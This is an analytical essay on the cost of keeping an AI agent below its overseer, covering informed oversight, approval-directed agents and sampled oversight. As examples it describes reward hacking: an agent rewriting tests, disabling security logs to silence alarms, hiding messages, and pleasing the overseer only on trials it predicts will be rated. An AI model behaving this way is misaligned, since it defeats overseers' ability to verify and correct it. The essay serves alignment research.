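# The cost of keeping an AI agent less capable than its overseer, and how to measure it

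## What it means to keep an agent below its overseer

Some proposals for building safe AI systems keep an AI agent weaker, less informed or more restricted than its evaluator, so that the evaluator can judge everything the agent does. The restriction may make the agent less useful or more expensive than one built without it. Researchers call this kind of penalty an alignment tax. Nobody seems to have directly measured how large the tax would be in this case, although a good deal of theoretical and experimental work is closely related.

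For example, a software company might let an AI coding agent propose changes to its program, but accept a change only if a human reviewer can follow what it does and why. Most changes are accepted. Occasionally the agent proposes a rewrite that runs twice as fast and passes every test, but the reviewer cannot understand it after an afternoon's reading, so the company rejects it. The company has this rule because the reviewer cannot tell whether rejecting the rewrite lost a sound, faster program or kept out a security hole.

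The *agent* is the AI system that acts or proposes actions. The *overseer* is the person, model or combination of both that evaluates the agent, so a reviewer with an AI assistant counts as one overseer. Developers have two main ways to get an agent to behave as its overseer wants. In imitation learning, the agent learns to reproduce examples of someone else's work. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent.

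An agent that learns by imitation seldom does anything surprising. Shah points out in a survey talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, that demonstrations carry no information about how to do a task better than the demonstrator. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may find a good method that nobody had thought of, but it may also fall into *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can simply rewrite the tests. An overseer who reliably detected reward hacking would remove much of the danger, which is why there is interest in keeping the agent below its overseer. But "below" has at least four meanings, and an agent can be below its overseer in one sense and well above it in another.

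### Four senses of "below"

Most literally, the agent is a weaker model than its overseer. For example, a company might have a large model review a small model's work. The *oversight margin* is the gap between the two on a stated measure of capability, knowledge or compute.

A wide margin in general ability does not guarantee good oversight, because the agent has the advantage of having produced the work being judged. *Informed oversight*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with puzzles. Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands in part of its answer, and the overseer wants to reward only fragments that belong to some complete solution. Even an overseer that is better at Sudoku may be unable to tell whether this fragment does, because most of the solutions it finds disagree with the fragment. A harder version uses a one-way function, a calculation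 that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to run backwards. If the overseer wants outputs that come from inputs beginning with 111, the agent can produce one instantly, but the overseer cannot check which input it came from.

A more demanding sense of "below" therefore requires the overseer to know everything relevant that the agent knows. *Informed oversight* requires the overseer's rating to be, from the agent's point of view, an efficient estimate of the action's real value. The agent then has no private knowledge that would let it predict where the rating goes wrong, so pursuing high ratings amounts to pursuing real value. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) splits the ideal into two requirements, that the overseer knows everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and that the overseer correctly endorses that output.

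Shah illustrates the problem with an agent that is asked to write a new novel but stitches one together from passages in five library books. An overseer who sees only the manuscript would have to search the whole library to catch this, while one who knew which books the agent had used would have to check only those five. Knowing what the agent knows can therefore reduce the work of oversight, although developing a way to find that out also takes work.

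It can also, in principle, hold when the agent is more capable than its overseer. The DeepMind document assumes a superhuman system and proposes using that system to reveal its own reasons. In debate, for example, two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. If the method worked perfectly, the judge would be fully informed about the output despite being much less capable than either debater.

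The company's review rule belongs to a different family, in which the agent earns reward only for plans the overseer endorses. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to the proposals of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes an agent that optimises each action for something like the rating, from 1 to 5, that a person would give on seeing it. Such an *approval reward* depends on how useful the overseer expects the action to be, not on what the action later causes. The agent may well be a better programmer than the reviewer, and is below the reviewer only in the sense that its cleverest ideas earn nothing when the reviewer cannot follow them. The reverse is just as easy to set up. A small model rewarded only for test results is weaker than the engineers who run it, yet none of them has to endorse anything it does.

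An overseer's endorsement means little if the overseer is easy to fool. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) defines verifiability with this in mind. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and another, the verifier, estimates how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover counts as verifiable if its solutions are always correct and convincing, and if no "sneaky" prover from the same family of models can convince the verifier that a wrong solution is correct. By that standard, a reviewer who accepts every well-explained change is not keeping the coding agent below its overseer.

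In the remaining sense, the overseer gets more time or compute than the agent, such as a day to examine what the agent wrote in a minute, or a longer run of the same model. Extra resources help only if the overseer uses them well. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave human raters an AI assistant for checking the factual accuracy of AI outputs. The raters became more accurate, but they relied on the assistant too heavily when it showed its own explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The experiment did not test what happens to an agent that learns from the ratings, so it bears on the oversight margin and only indirectly on the tax. Some gaps in knowledge also remain on any realistic budget. For example, an overseer with a thousand times the agent's compute still cannot invert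 a good one-way function.

### Fixed and moving bounds

All four senses leave open whether the overseer stays the same. A *fixed* bound stays at one level, most often that of an unaided human. The reviewer at the software company sets a fixed bound if she works alone and the company never gives her better tools. A *moving* bound rises with the agent because the overseer improves too. One way to improve the overseer is amplification, which means giving a person or model more time, tools or copies of the agent.

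The two readings of "below its overseer" lead to very different expectations about cost. Shah grants that AI systems will never exceed the supervision people give them, then asks what would follow if that supervision approximated the conclusions of a person with 1,000 years to think. An agent that learned to reach the same conclusions in a few minutes would be below its overseer but presumably also superintelligent. Someone who takes the phrase to mean "no better than a person" will expect the cost to be ruinous, while someone who thinks the limit rises with the overseer's ability will mostly want to know what it costs to keep the overseer ahead.

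Even a fixed bound applies only to each decision separately, so an agent whose every step a competent person could understand can still work much faster than that person, and in many copies. The moving bound is only as good as the measure that defines it. An overseer may gain compute at every stage and still fall behind in understanding why the agent acted as it did.

### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an equally useful one built without regard to alignment. *Alignment Tax*, another LessWrong reference page, counts developer time, extra compute and lost performance as costs. For a bounded agent, the natural comparison is with an *unbounded baseline*, the same kind of agent trained without the restriction that keeps it less capable than its overseer.

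*Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea of an alignment tax, and Christiano with popularizing the term. Yudkowsky had estimated that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than a rival that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. The earliest use listed in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a talk Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, in which he credited Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

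Machine-learning researchers took up the phrase "alignment tax" in papers on language models from 2021, and its meaning has since changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for a drop in benchmark scores after alignment training, and considers a loss of 2–5% tolerable on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The guide limits the term to abilities that careful prompting can bring back, and calls permanent losses "catastrophic forgetting". *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for the side effects that training a model towards one value has on its other values. Neither usage covers the cost of keeping an agent less capable than its overseer, so a low "alignment tax" in a paper of this kind is weak evidence that this cost is low.

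Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* offers a more useful division. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability relative to an unaligned baseline. Leike would also express this as the extra compute needed to make up the loss. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

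The coding company could face all three taxes. It incurs a performance tax whenever the reviewer rejects a good change, or when the company uses a smaller model so that a larger one can check it. The development tax covers training the overseer, collecting ratings and building tools that reveal what the agent knew. The time-to-deployment tax is the time the company waits if a new agent is ready before anyone can oversee it.

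Leike's figures suggest that development cost and delay were modest for early language models. Leike roughly estimates that InstructGPT, OpenAI's first model of this type, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model beneath it. Most of the work did not depend on the size of the model. The alignment process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three. These figures are a poor guide to a moving bound, where the overseer has to improve whenever the agent does, so at least part of the development cost should grow with the agent's ability. Leike concedes a similar limit on time savings, since faster routines for today's models will not help once models do work that people struggle to evaluate.

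Whether a given tax is tolerable depends on who is competing with whom, and over what. Alignment researchers call an aligned system *competitive* if it does about as well as an unaligned alternative at about the same cost. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already separated performance, cost and date, which roughly match Leike's three taxes. If the first project to reach some threshold gains control of everything, a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, the date hardly matters, while cost and performance matter a great deal. Kokotajlo guessed that schemes that train agents to imitate humans and then scale them up would do decently on date and less well on cost and performance, but called these judgements "mere hot takes".

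Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch. A much higher tax may be tolerable in alignment research, where the AI system is not competing for customers. If automated alignment work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer might well accept. This example assumes that the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next.

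### Overhead and ceiling

The overhead of a restriction can be stated as a percentage of extra compute only if the bounded agent can eventually catch up. Suppose the unbounded coding agent fixes 60% of the bugs in some collection, and the bounded one needs 30% more compute to do the same. The restriction then has a *compute tax* of 30%, and anyone with enough money can make up the difference by buying more compute. Now suppose the bounded agent levels off at 70% however much compute it gets, while the unbounded one goes on to 80%. The bounded agent has reached a *capability ceiling*, and the compute tax at 80% is undefined because no amount of compute closes the gap.

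Training a model to write solutions that a verifier can check may lower its accuracy, an overhead that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls the legibility tax. The paper's remedy is to leave the original solver alone and train a separate translator to turn the solver's convoluted solution into a checkable form with the same answer. The software company could likewise let the agent write whatever works, then have another model turn it into something the reviewer can follow. The second model uses more compute, but the company keeps the solution. This fails when no form of the solution is simple enough for the reviewer to check.

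Shah illustrates a ceiling with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked crazy to human observers but proved crucial to the program's success. AlphaGo could find it because its reward depended on winning and losing, not on human approval of each move. An agent trained on human opinions of each move would have learned to avoid this one, and more training would have made it avoid the move more reliably.

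The overseer sets the ceiling on the agent's performance in that example. If the human judge is replaced with a program that can search far enough ahead to see why the move is good, the agent can earn reward for it, but the search takes extra computation. A moving bound is an attempt to repeat this substitution at each new ceiling, so that the agent can keep improving in return for more overhead. It succeeds only on tasks where a stronger overseer is available and recognises the better action.

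An agent with a performance ceiling may still be useful. The worst case in *Alignment Tax* is a "Max Tax", where aligning a system eliminates all of its performance, and an agent that stops at 70% of bugs is far from that. But a comparison at a single level of compute can't show whether a ceiling exists. A bounded agent that scores five points below its baseline may need only a somewhat longer run to catch up, or it may already have stopped improving.

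## The argument over approving only what the overseer understands

In the comments on one of Paul Christiano's essays about designing rewards, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked why an overseer can't simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand. The agent could then do no better than its overseer, but Dai thought this should be fine because developers could amplify the agent later. Christiano answered that the agent would always miss some good actions, since new ones would be out of reach by the time amplification had caught up with the old ones.

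### Approval-directed agents

Dai's rule comes from the *approval-directed agent*, a design that Christiano proposed in December 2014. Christiano describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur would therefore play a move like AlphaGo's move 37 only if it expected Hugh to understand the move's purpose.

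Christiano acknowledged this limit. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano still expected the design to capture the benefits of ordinary goal-directed behaviour in most situations, and to fail more gently. If Hugh were bored and careless, Arthur would be listless, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the fact. If Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh had expected, some of its intelligence would be wasted. Christiano called that a serious problem, but one that trial and error could fix.

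The design also has other drawbacks. Approval may be harder to learn, because there is far more data about what leads to what than about what a particular person approves of. Hugh also has to rate actions carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is very probably the best action and the ratings don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

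Christiano planned to start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both in parallel. At each stage, an overseer only slightly smarter than the agent might then be enough, as long as the agent had no information hidden from the overseer. By asking the question, Dai was therefore defending Christiano's earlier proposal, and later quoted the 2014 essay back to him.

### Christiano's argument step by step

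Let action X be something like the rewrite that the software company's reviewer could not follow. Christiano's reply to Dai then runs roughly as follows:

1. X has good consequences, but finding out why is very hard.
2. Training can teach an agent that X works without giving anyone the explanation.
3. An overseer who approves only what it understands gives X a low rating, so the agent never takes X.
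4. If the explanation is complicated, amplification may not produce an overseer who understands X until the agent is much more capable.
5. By then there will be a more sophisticated action Y, which works for reasons that are beyond the new overseer.
6. An agent judged by results can use X now and Y later, so the bounded agent remains behind.

Christiano finds it plausible that human intelligence depends heavily on regularities like those in the first step. Bakers, for instance, raised bread with sourdough for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and an overseer who required an explanation would have stopped them. The second step also seems realistic, since the protein-folding program AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than any person can.

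In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies it with an inscrutable argument from physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large space of things the AI could do. "Permanently" is stronger than the forum argument supports, because in that argument X eventually becomes available and only the lag persists.

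The argument depends most on its fifth step, which Christiano asserts with little support. Some invented numbers show what the step requires. Suppose an agent needs capability equal to an action's difficulty to find it, an overseer needs ten times that difficulty to understand why the action works, and amplification makes the overseer five times as capable as the agent. An agent at 100 then has an overseer at 500, who understands actions up to a difficulty of 50. There is always a Y out of reach, as Christiano says, but at every stage the bounded agent performs like an unbounded agent half as capable. If amplification made the overseer ten times as capable as the agent, the loss would disappear.

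The result is much worse if the difficulty of understanding actions grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Suppose understanding an action takes capability equal to the square of its difficulty. The overseer at 500 then understands actions up to a difficulty of about 22. When the agent reaches 1,000 and its overseer 5,000, the limit is about 71, so the usable share of what the agent can find has dropped from 22% to 7%. If some valuable actions resemble one-way functions, no practical overseer can understand them, and the agent has a true capability ceiling. Christiano's argument is compatible with all of these cases. It gives a reason to expect a tax where the difficulty of explaining actions grows faster than amplification can compensate for, but it doesn't indicate how large that tax would be. Even the steady factor of two is hard to convert into compute, because doubling an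 agent's capability might take much more than double the compute.

### Approving an action because it works

Dai then asked why the overseer needs the explanation at all. If X keeps turning out well, the overseer can see this and approve X. Dai had used "understand" to mean only that the overseer can see for itself that an action is good, whether or not it can say why. The software company's reviewer judges this way whenever she accepts an unread library because thousands of other programs run on it without trouble.

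Christiano replied that accepting "well it worked, didn't it?" as a reason to approve an action brings back the original danger, because the agent may know why the action only looked good. His example is an agent that defends a computer network. The owner wants protection from attack and gives a high reward whenever there appears to have been no attack, so the agent searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude there was none.

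Suppose the agent changes the logging system's settings and the alarms stop. The change may have closed a hole that intruders were using, or it may have stopped the logs from recording them. The owner sees no alarms in either case and gives the same reward. Further days without alarms add little evidence, because that evidence comes from the logging system the agent altered. An overseer who had to approve the change in advance would ask what it does to the logs. If she could not find out, she would refuse, and the company would go without the change even if it would have closed the hole.

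Dai then suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had come up with the idea itself. People already approve plans of their own that have unforeseen bad consequences, and Dai asked why this would be any worse. Christiano thought the difference was in how someone arrives at a plan. People who work out a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works, because the reasons led them to it. A very powerful search doesn't ensure that understanding, and Christiano considers such searches frightening even when a person runs them. Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, and it favours any action that earns a high rating, including actions that exploit a gap in the overseer's judgement.

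Dai still objected that someone with an imperfect attack detector who tries one defence after another may well find one that merely fools the detector, and then do more of the same. People can make this same mistake without any AI involved. Christiano had already granted much of this. He wrote that reasoning that "stuff like X" has worked before is too important to leave out, and that an overseer who uses it exposes even an approval-directed agent to the danger, while an overseer who avoids it gives up competitiveness.

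Dai's example is a good one, and it makes the dispute a matter of degree. The danger of trusting a track record depends on how much searching produced the action and whether the agent can tamper with the evidence of success. The reviewer can safely trust the rewrite's running time because it is easy to measure on a machine the agent can't touch. She has much less reason to trust a clean security record, since a hole in the new code might go unused for years, and very little reason to trust a track record for the logging system.

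### Why a smarter overseer may still not know enough

Dai guessed that the overseer was at a disadvantage because the agent has absorbed everything in its past training, whereas the overseer starts each evaluation from the same fixed state of knowledge. Dai suggested that the overseer might look at the training data too. Christiano agreed that this was a reason for hope, but saw no guarantee that the overseer would learn as much from the data as the agent had. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its actions, and the model may pick up patterns that no deliberate study of the same data would find.

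This is the *informed oversight problem* of how the overseer can find out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. Christiano first illustrated it with an agent that is supposed to paint original pictures but may copy, like the agent that stitched its novel together from library books. If the agent consults a store of reference images, the overseer can check which ones it looked at. But if training has fixed the paintings in the agent's parameters, she would need new techniques for reading them out, and being a better painter than the agent would not help her much.

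Sometimes the agent can show its working. In the Sudoku example, it can hand over the complete solution from which it took the fragment. *Informed oversight* contrasts this with an overseer who wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden message. The agent can prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The overseer has to give every picture the same score, so she either rewards the pictures with messages or fails to reward the clean ones. In such cases she needs the agent's best argument against its own proposal, but an agent rewarded for approval has no obvious reason to provide one.

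*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes setting the penalty for a forbidden action in inverse proportion to the chance of catching it, so the overseer needs only a method that catches such actions occasionally. Suppose a copied painting earns a reward of 1 and the overseer recognises one copy in a thousand. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected reward for knowingly copying is 0.999 minus 1, just below zero. A penalty this large also magnifies the effect of false alarms. If the overseer wrongly accuses one original in ten thousand, an agent that paints originals loses about a tenth of its expected reward, and it may learn to avoid any style that attracts suspicion.

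Christiano's standard for adequate oversight, like the efficient estimate described earlier, doesn't require the overseer to know everything, only that the agent know nothing that lets it predict where the ratings go wrong. Christiano later worked on a related property called *universality*. A universal overseer is better informed than any particular simpler computation, including the agent's. Suppose the agent picks one action over another because it expects a higher rating. A universal overseer gives the higher rating to the action it believes is better, and it has already taken account of everything the agent knows, so nothing the agent knows is a reason to distrust the choice.

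An overseer can understand an agent's work without following every step of its reasoning. Christiano points out that linear regression, the standard way of fitting a straight line to data, probably uses no knowledge that its user lacks, although running it is far easier than designing the same model by hand. An overseer can use the result without redoing the work. If much of what advanced agents do is like this, the review rule could be much looser and less burdensome than "reject whatever you can't follow".

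A stricter rule doesn't necessarily make the agent safer either. Another participant in the discussion imagined an agent that searches for plans that serve a harmful aim but look good to the overseer, and gives each one an ordinary explanation. Low ratings for confusing actions would not stop it. Dai replied that further training should favour a similar agent that puts more weight on looking good and less on the harmful aim, until the aim disappears. The other participant agreed in theory but said that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this in practice, and compared the agent to a lobbyist or a spy. Dai answered that lobbyists and spies know more than the people they deceive, while an amplified overseer sees what the agent sees and has more computing power. Neither claimed to know what would happen in that case. The software company could reject every baffling rewrite and still accept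 a harmful change with clear comments, and would then have lost good software without getting the protection it wanted.

Dai had further doubts about cost, and asked why developers should use rewards at all if an amplified overseer can already demonstrate the behaviour they want and the agent could imitate it. Christiano did not see how an agent trained only by imitation could be competitive. He thought that even having an overseer ten times as expensive as the agent could be a small disadvantage compared with giving up reinforcement learning. He accepted that the worry about rewards would go away if reinforcement learning added nothing.

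Dai also suspected that a complicated overseer would make the agent perform worse. An agent maximising a simple score can predict that score with little computation, so it can try out many candidate actions. An agent predicting an elaborate judge uses more of its capacity on each prediction, so it tests fewer candidates and has less room for good rules of thumb. It would still perform worse for this reason even if the overseer understood and approved every good action.

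### Byrnes on unavoidable trade-offs

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to hope for safety without any loss of capability. He pictures a dial on an AI system that runs from "more safe but less capable" to "less safe but more capable". He dislikes such dials but considers them inevitable, so finding one in a proposal is no reason to discard it. It is more useful to measure how much capability the system loses for each gain in safety.

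One of Byrnes's reasons is that people are slow and expensive. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer spends one minute on each, an hour of the agent's work needs nearly 17 hours of review. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total cost. These problems remain whether or not the reviewers understand what they see, so Byrnes could be right about the tax even if Dai is right that amplification eventually makes every good action understandable.

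The argument is strongest when a person must approve each action before the agent takes it, and weaker when people rate a sample of actions during training and the finished agent then works alone. In the amplification scheme that Christiano describes to 80,000 Hours, several copies of the current AI take over more and more of the overseer's work, and the human's role is minimal by the end of training. This removes most of the delay, but the safety of the result then depends on each generation of copies staying aligned. One reader objected to Byrnes that the trade-off should shrink as alignment methods improve, and that better human feedback arguably makes a system perform better. Some alignment work could then leave performance unchanged or improve it, but having a person approve every action would still take time.

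Byrnes distinguishes a modest tax from one of 100%, where an unsafe AI could devise and carry out plans that a safe one couldn't, even with extra time, money and compute. He suggested that people who call a technique uncompetitive often fear this kind of limit on capability, and asked whether they would really reject a tax of 1%. Christiano's argument about X and Y concerns that limit, while human reviewers are an expense that a developer could choose to pay for.

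Developers may not accept this loss of usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and who pick the measures that give the most safety for the usefulness lost. On that model, a rule against inscrutable actions competes with every other precaution. Redwood also cautions that developers don't necessarily decide this way. Byrnes accepts that it helps if outsiders can check what tradeoff a developer has chosen, because then someone can enforce it, but thinks that keeping the loss of usefulness small matters in any case.

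### The comparison with supervising people

Organisations already accept a similar loss when they supervise talented staff. A manager who insists on understanding everything will hold back any employee quicker than the manager. Judging such employees by results gets more out of them, but it is also a well-known way to lose control of what they do. A bank that limits how much its best trader may stake gives up profit in good years to protect itself from large losses in a bad one.

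One commentator thinks this kind of supervision plausibly loses most of the potential productivity of many of the most capable people, and that institutions often decide the alternative is worse. If so, a society can tolerate a very large loss of productivity for a long time, and might accept one again for AI. But the estimate is a guess, and the comparison is weaker evidence of what happens when a rival removes the restraints altogether, because most firms compete with firms whose staff are under similar restraints.

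Byrnes thinks that comparing an AI and its supervisor to an employee and a manager understates how strange the AI case is. In process-based supervision, an AI earns reward for steps that its supervisor endorses and not for outcomes. The approach is now also called MONA, and researchers have tested a related restriction under that name. Byrnes has never heard of a manager and an employee who work together in this way, and in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* he warns that anyone who pictures a manager with an uncommitted employee has misunderstood the idea. He also stresses that the same plan for supervising an AI's proposals may have very different results depending on where the AI's abilities come from, such as reinforcement learning or the imitation of human text.

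An employee whose manager rejects her idea can still argue for it, bring it back next year, or leave and found a competitor. But a low rating in training changes the agent itself, making it less likely to propose anything similar. The company may then see fewer and fewer rejected proposals and conclude that it loses almost nothing by keeping the rule, when in fact the agent has stopped looking for the ideas that the rule would exclude.

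Economists have a measure for the cost of delegating to someone who knows more than you do. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* calls it "agency rents", roughly what the better-informed party gains at the other's expense. An employee who exaggerates how long a job takes, and spends the spare hours as she likes, collects a rent. When a reviewer rejects a sound rewrite, the company loses a faster program but nobody gains from the rejection, so measuring rents would not capture the loss Christiano has in mind.

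### Whether human-level reasoning is enough

Another commenter on Christiano's essay questioned whether a ceiling at human level would be so bad. The commenter built on Yudkowsky's remark that an exact imitation of a person has the same alignment properties as that person, which is not true of an agent trained to maximise the person's approval. If the person is reasonably trustworthy, the commenter argued, an AI with that level of moral reasoning might well be enough to reach an acceptable future, especially if it later hands control back. Researchers could then work on something other than amplification.

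Christiano answered that judging whether people in some future situation still adequately control and understand it is harder than the moral questions. He also thought it unwise to use powerful optimisation to produce outcomes that merely look great to human-level reasoning. This counts against an agent that searches hard for human approval, but much less against a faithful imitation of a person, which does no such search. The two agreed on the narrower claim, because Christiano accepted that human-level reasoning would be enough as long as nobody else was developing AI that reasons better than people.

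The argument therefore depends heavily on competition. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, since people who could opt out would take things slowly and carefully. He then softened this, saying that people also want to be richer next year whatever their rivals do, so without competition the problem might be about a third as large. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that he cares more about aligned AI being competitive than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does, which is more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Someone who needs an AI for one narrow job can accept tight limits on its other capabilities. Christiano expects the first developers of advanced AI to have little room to slow down, because others will have systems almost as good.

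### Observations that would favour each side

The software company could learn a lot by keeping the rewrites its reviewer rejects and having a better-equipped overseer re-examine them each year to find which were sound. If Dai is right, the share of good rewrites that the company rejects should fall towards zero as its overseers improve. If Christiano is right, each new overseer will recognize many of the good rewrites that were rejected earlier, but will also reject good ones among the agent's latest proposals. A steady share of good proposals rejected would point to a constant overhead, and a growing share to something closer to a ceiling. The proposals would have to come from an unbounded baseline, because an agent trained on the reviewer's ratings would gradually stop writing what she rejects.

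Experimenters could test how far an overseer can trust a track record by planting actions that appear to succeed but actually fail. If overseers who know only the record seldom approve these actions, that would support Dai's relaxed rule. Frequent approval would make Christiano's worry more serious, particularly if it happens when the agent has searched extensively. An even simpler experiment could address Dai's question about imitation by training one agent to imitate an amplified overseer and another on the same overseer's ratings, with equal compute for both. If the two perform equally well, developers can keep the amplified overseer and drop the rewards.

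Byrnes would be wrong to rule out a zero tax if a bounded agent matched its baseline on quality, speed and price after all the reviewing was counted. A measured tax of 1% would support his claim and would also be good news for Dai. The case for settling for human-level reasoning depends on what other developers do, so no experiment on a single agent can decide it. That case would be stronger if customers and governments kept using bounded systems while more capable unbounded ones were on sale, or if an enforced agreement kept the unbounded ones off the market.

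## What a stronger overseer costs in theory

An overseer that knows more than its agent will usually be slower and more expensive to run. Christiano accepts this, but argues that the alignment tax could be small because developers need the overseer only to produce training data. Once the agent has learned what the overseer approves of, it acts on its own, as fast as any other agent of its size. Christiano's target is *additive overhead*, a modest fixed cost that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the agent. For example, $1 million of oversight would add 10% to the cost of a $10 million training run, but only 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion one.

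Let A be the overseer's rating of an action and V the action's real value to the users. Training on A loses nothing if A is the efficient estimate of V described earlier. Christiano thinks this is a realistic goal because the overseer can work much harder than the agent. It might spend several hours, and hundreds of queries to AI assistants as capable as the agent, on a decision the agent made in a minute, without slowing down the finished agent.

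Even a very inefficient aligned system could therefore be valuable. Few customers would want one that was a tenth as efficient as its unaligned rivals, but it could serve as the overseer that trains a faster agent. Its inefficiency would matter only in proportion to how often training used it. This assumes that the faster agent behaves as well in situations the overseer never rated as in those it rated.

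### Rating a random sample of trials

In *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from many trials, but the overseer rates only a few of them. Christiano told Dai that a resource-intensive overseer is acceptable if this works. If rating a trial takes ten times the resources the agent uses to run it, the overseer has to rate fewer than one trial in ten to keep the total used for ratings below the total used by the agent.

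One of Christiano's methods starts from a reward R that is easy to compute, such as whether a program passes its tests. The agent receives R in every trial. In a randomly chosen fraction ε of trials, the overseer also produces its rating A, and the agent receives an extra reward of (A − R)/ε. Over many trials, the extra reward averages ε × (A − R)/ε = A − R, so the agent's total reward averages R + (A − R) = A, even though the overseer rates only a few trials.

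The saving adds noise, because the correction is usually zero and occasionally very large. Its average square is (A − R)²/ε and its average is A − R, so its variance is (A − R)²(1/ε − 1). If d is the typical size of A − R (its root mean square), the corrections add a variance of d²(1/ε − 1), which is 99d² at ε = 1/100.

Some invented numbers show how the noise and the savings balance. Suppose the agent's part of each trial costs 1 unit of compute and a rating costs k = 10. Suppose also that all other noise in the reward has a variance of 1, and that the compute needed to reach a given performance is proportional to the cost per trial times the variance. Compared with training on R alone, the cost is then

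(1 + kε) × (1 + d²(1/ε − 1)).

Rating more trials raises the first factor and lowers the second. Their product is smallest at ε = d/√(k(1 − d²)), where it equals (√(1 − d²) + d√k)². If R typically differs from the overseer's rating by a tenth of the ordinary noise (d = 0.1), the overseer should rate about 3.2% of trials, and training costs 1.72 times as much as it would on R alone. If R is ten times more accurate (d = 0.01), the overseer should rate about 0.3% of trials, and the cost falls to 1.06 times. Rating every trial would raise the cost to 11 times in both cases. The table gives the same calculation for more expensive overseers.

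| Cost of one rating (k) | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | Every trial rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.72 | 5.99 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.21 | 3.98 | 34.4 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 17.3 | 278 | 1,001 |

On these assumptions, the compute tax depends almost entirely on d√k. Developers can use an overseer a hundred times as expensive without raising the tax if their cheap reward becomes ten times as accurate. If the cheap reward is inaccurate, even a moderately expensive overseer makes the tax high, because she has to rate a large share of the trials.

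With a tax of 72%, the overhead grows in proportion to the length of the training run. To make it a fixed amount instead, developers would have to keep reducing d. Christiano suggests training a model to predict A from everything available, including R, and using its prediction in place of R. How much training that model needs depends on how hard it is to learn what the overseer approves of, which he thinks is unrelated to the difficulty of the task itself. Developers could also choose the most informative trials for the overseer to rate, or ask it general questions instead of having it rate individual actions.

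Predicting approval is probably harder to separate from understanding the task than this suggests. A model can learn fairly quickly that a reviewer dislikes code without comments, but to predict whether she would find a flaw in a new encryption scheme, it needs much of the knowledge required to find the flaw. If new tasks keep requiring predictions like the second, d stays large and so does the percentage.

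Christiano guessed that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more than the alternative, or even twice as much. He still aimed for no extra cost, because he suspected that many designs that seemed slightly inefficient would prove completely impractical.

### Errors that random checks miss

The calculation uses only the typical size of R's errors, so two choices of R with the same d can be very different in practice. Suppose R matches the overseer's rating exactly in all but one trial in 10,000, where the agent disables the security logs and R is too high by 10. Then, as before, d is 0.1, the best ε is 3.2%, and the formula gives a cost of 1.72. The average reward is correct over an infinitely long run, but in a run of 100,000 trials the agent disables the logs about ten times, and there is a 72% chance that the overseer rates none of those trials. If it does rate one, the agent receives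 a correction of about −315, which could disrupt the rest of its training.

The method also relies on the agent being unable to predict which trials the overseer will rate. An agent that could predict this would do best by pleasing the overseer in those trials and scoring well on R in the rest. Christiano makes a similar point when he writes that the technical limits on how rarely one can oversee come from adversarial errors, not from the amount of information the agent needs. Extra sampling also doesn't help if the overseer's own ratings are wrong, because it only brings the agent closer to A, while the users care about V.

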